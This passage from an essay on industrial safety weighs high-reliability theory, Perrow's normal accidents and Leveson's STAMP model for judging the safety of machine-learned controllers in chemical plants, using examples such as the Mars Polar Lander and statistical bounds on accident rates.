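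The strongest objection to the theory is that the researchers chose organizations for their good records and treated what they had in common as the cause of those records. Organizations with bad records may have had the same habits. The evidence on learned controllers has the same problem, because the best-known deployments were all introduced carefully and there is no public group of carelessly introduced ones to compare them with.

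The carriers and control centers also had advantages that a plant with a new controller may lack. Their technology was well understood and changed slowly, whereas machine learning changes the technology that plant staff need to understand. In peacetime, a carrier could also cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence, but a chemical company is less free to stop production because it has to keep selling chemicals.

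Under a test proposed by Roberts, an organization is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, but most of them don't count toward that total because they could not have caused a catastrophe. Counting decisions instead of years doesn't lower the statistical bound on the yearly accident rate either. After a year without an accident, the 95% upper bound is 3 / 105,000 accidents per decision, which over 105,000 decisions is still three accidents a year.

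### Leveson's constraints

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks both theories wrongly treat accidents as the result of failures. In her account, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), safety means enforcing constraints on how a whole system behaves. Each level, from regulators through managers to the control software, restricts the level below and needs feedback on whether the restrictions work. An accident happens when the controls are inadequate, whether or not any part has failed.

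Kletz's reactor is one of her examples, because the computer that held the cooling-water flow constant did what its designers had specified. Another is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Its legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded, as engineers would have expected. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines during the descent. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers had not accounted for the interaction between them.

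Every controller, human or automatic, needs a model of what it controls, and Leveson traces many accidents to a mismatch between that model and the real process. This explanation applies especially well to learned controllers. For example, if a technician corrects the chiller sensor that read 2 °F high, the networks' model of the plant becomes wrong even though nothing has broken.

She would therefore put less weight on the number of years without a reported accident and more on whether the controls still work. Leveson and Stephanopoulos argue that plants tend to become riskier over time, often under financial pressure, until an ordinary event sets off an accident. If they are right, the formula's constant rate understates the risk, because years of safe operation may encourage managers to cut the maintenance that kept the plant safe.

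The most serious weakness of this account is that it can explain nearly any accident afterward as a constraint that nobody enforced, just as Perrow can call nearly any accident normal. Before an accident, someone has to think of the constraint, and a team using STAMP can miss causes it doesn't already know about, just like the teams in the conventional hazard studies that Leveson and Stephanopoulos criticize. The method may prompt better questions, such as what model of the plant each controller uses, but it can't show that the list of constraints is complete.

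STAMP also doesn't by itself produce an accident rate that a company could compare with a target of 0.0001 accidents a year. Leveson might reply that such numbers are falsely precise for software, and the Bhopal safeguards show how misleading it can be to multiply failure probabilities. But a company still has to decide when a plant is safe enough to run. Leveson and colleagues say they have shown that the approach is practical on real systems. In one analysis, for NASA's exploration program, they found that pushing engineers to work faster would improve the schedule by less than 2% and make the design much less safe. That is a useful warning to managers, but it comes from their own model, and a prediction that matched later accidents would be better evidence.

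All three accounts are compatible with 12 years without a reported accident at four chemical units, so that record is no reason to prefer one of them. To compare them, researchers would have to rate many plants in advance for complexity and coupling, for the quality of training and learning, and for gaps in their safety constraints. They would then see which rating best predicted trouble. Accidents are too rare to use as the measure, so they would have to count fallbacks, trips and violated limits, and companies rarely publish that data.
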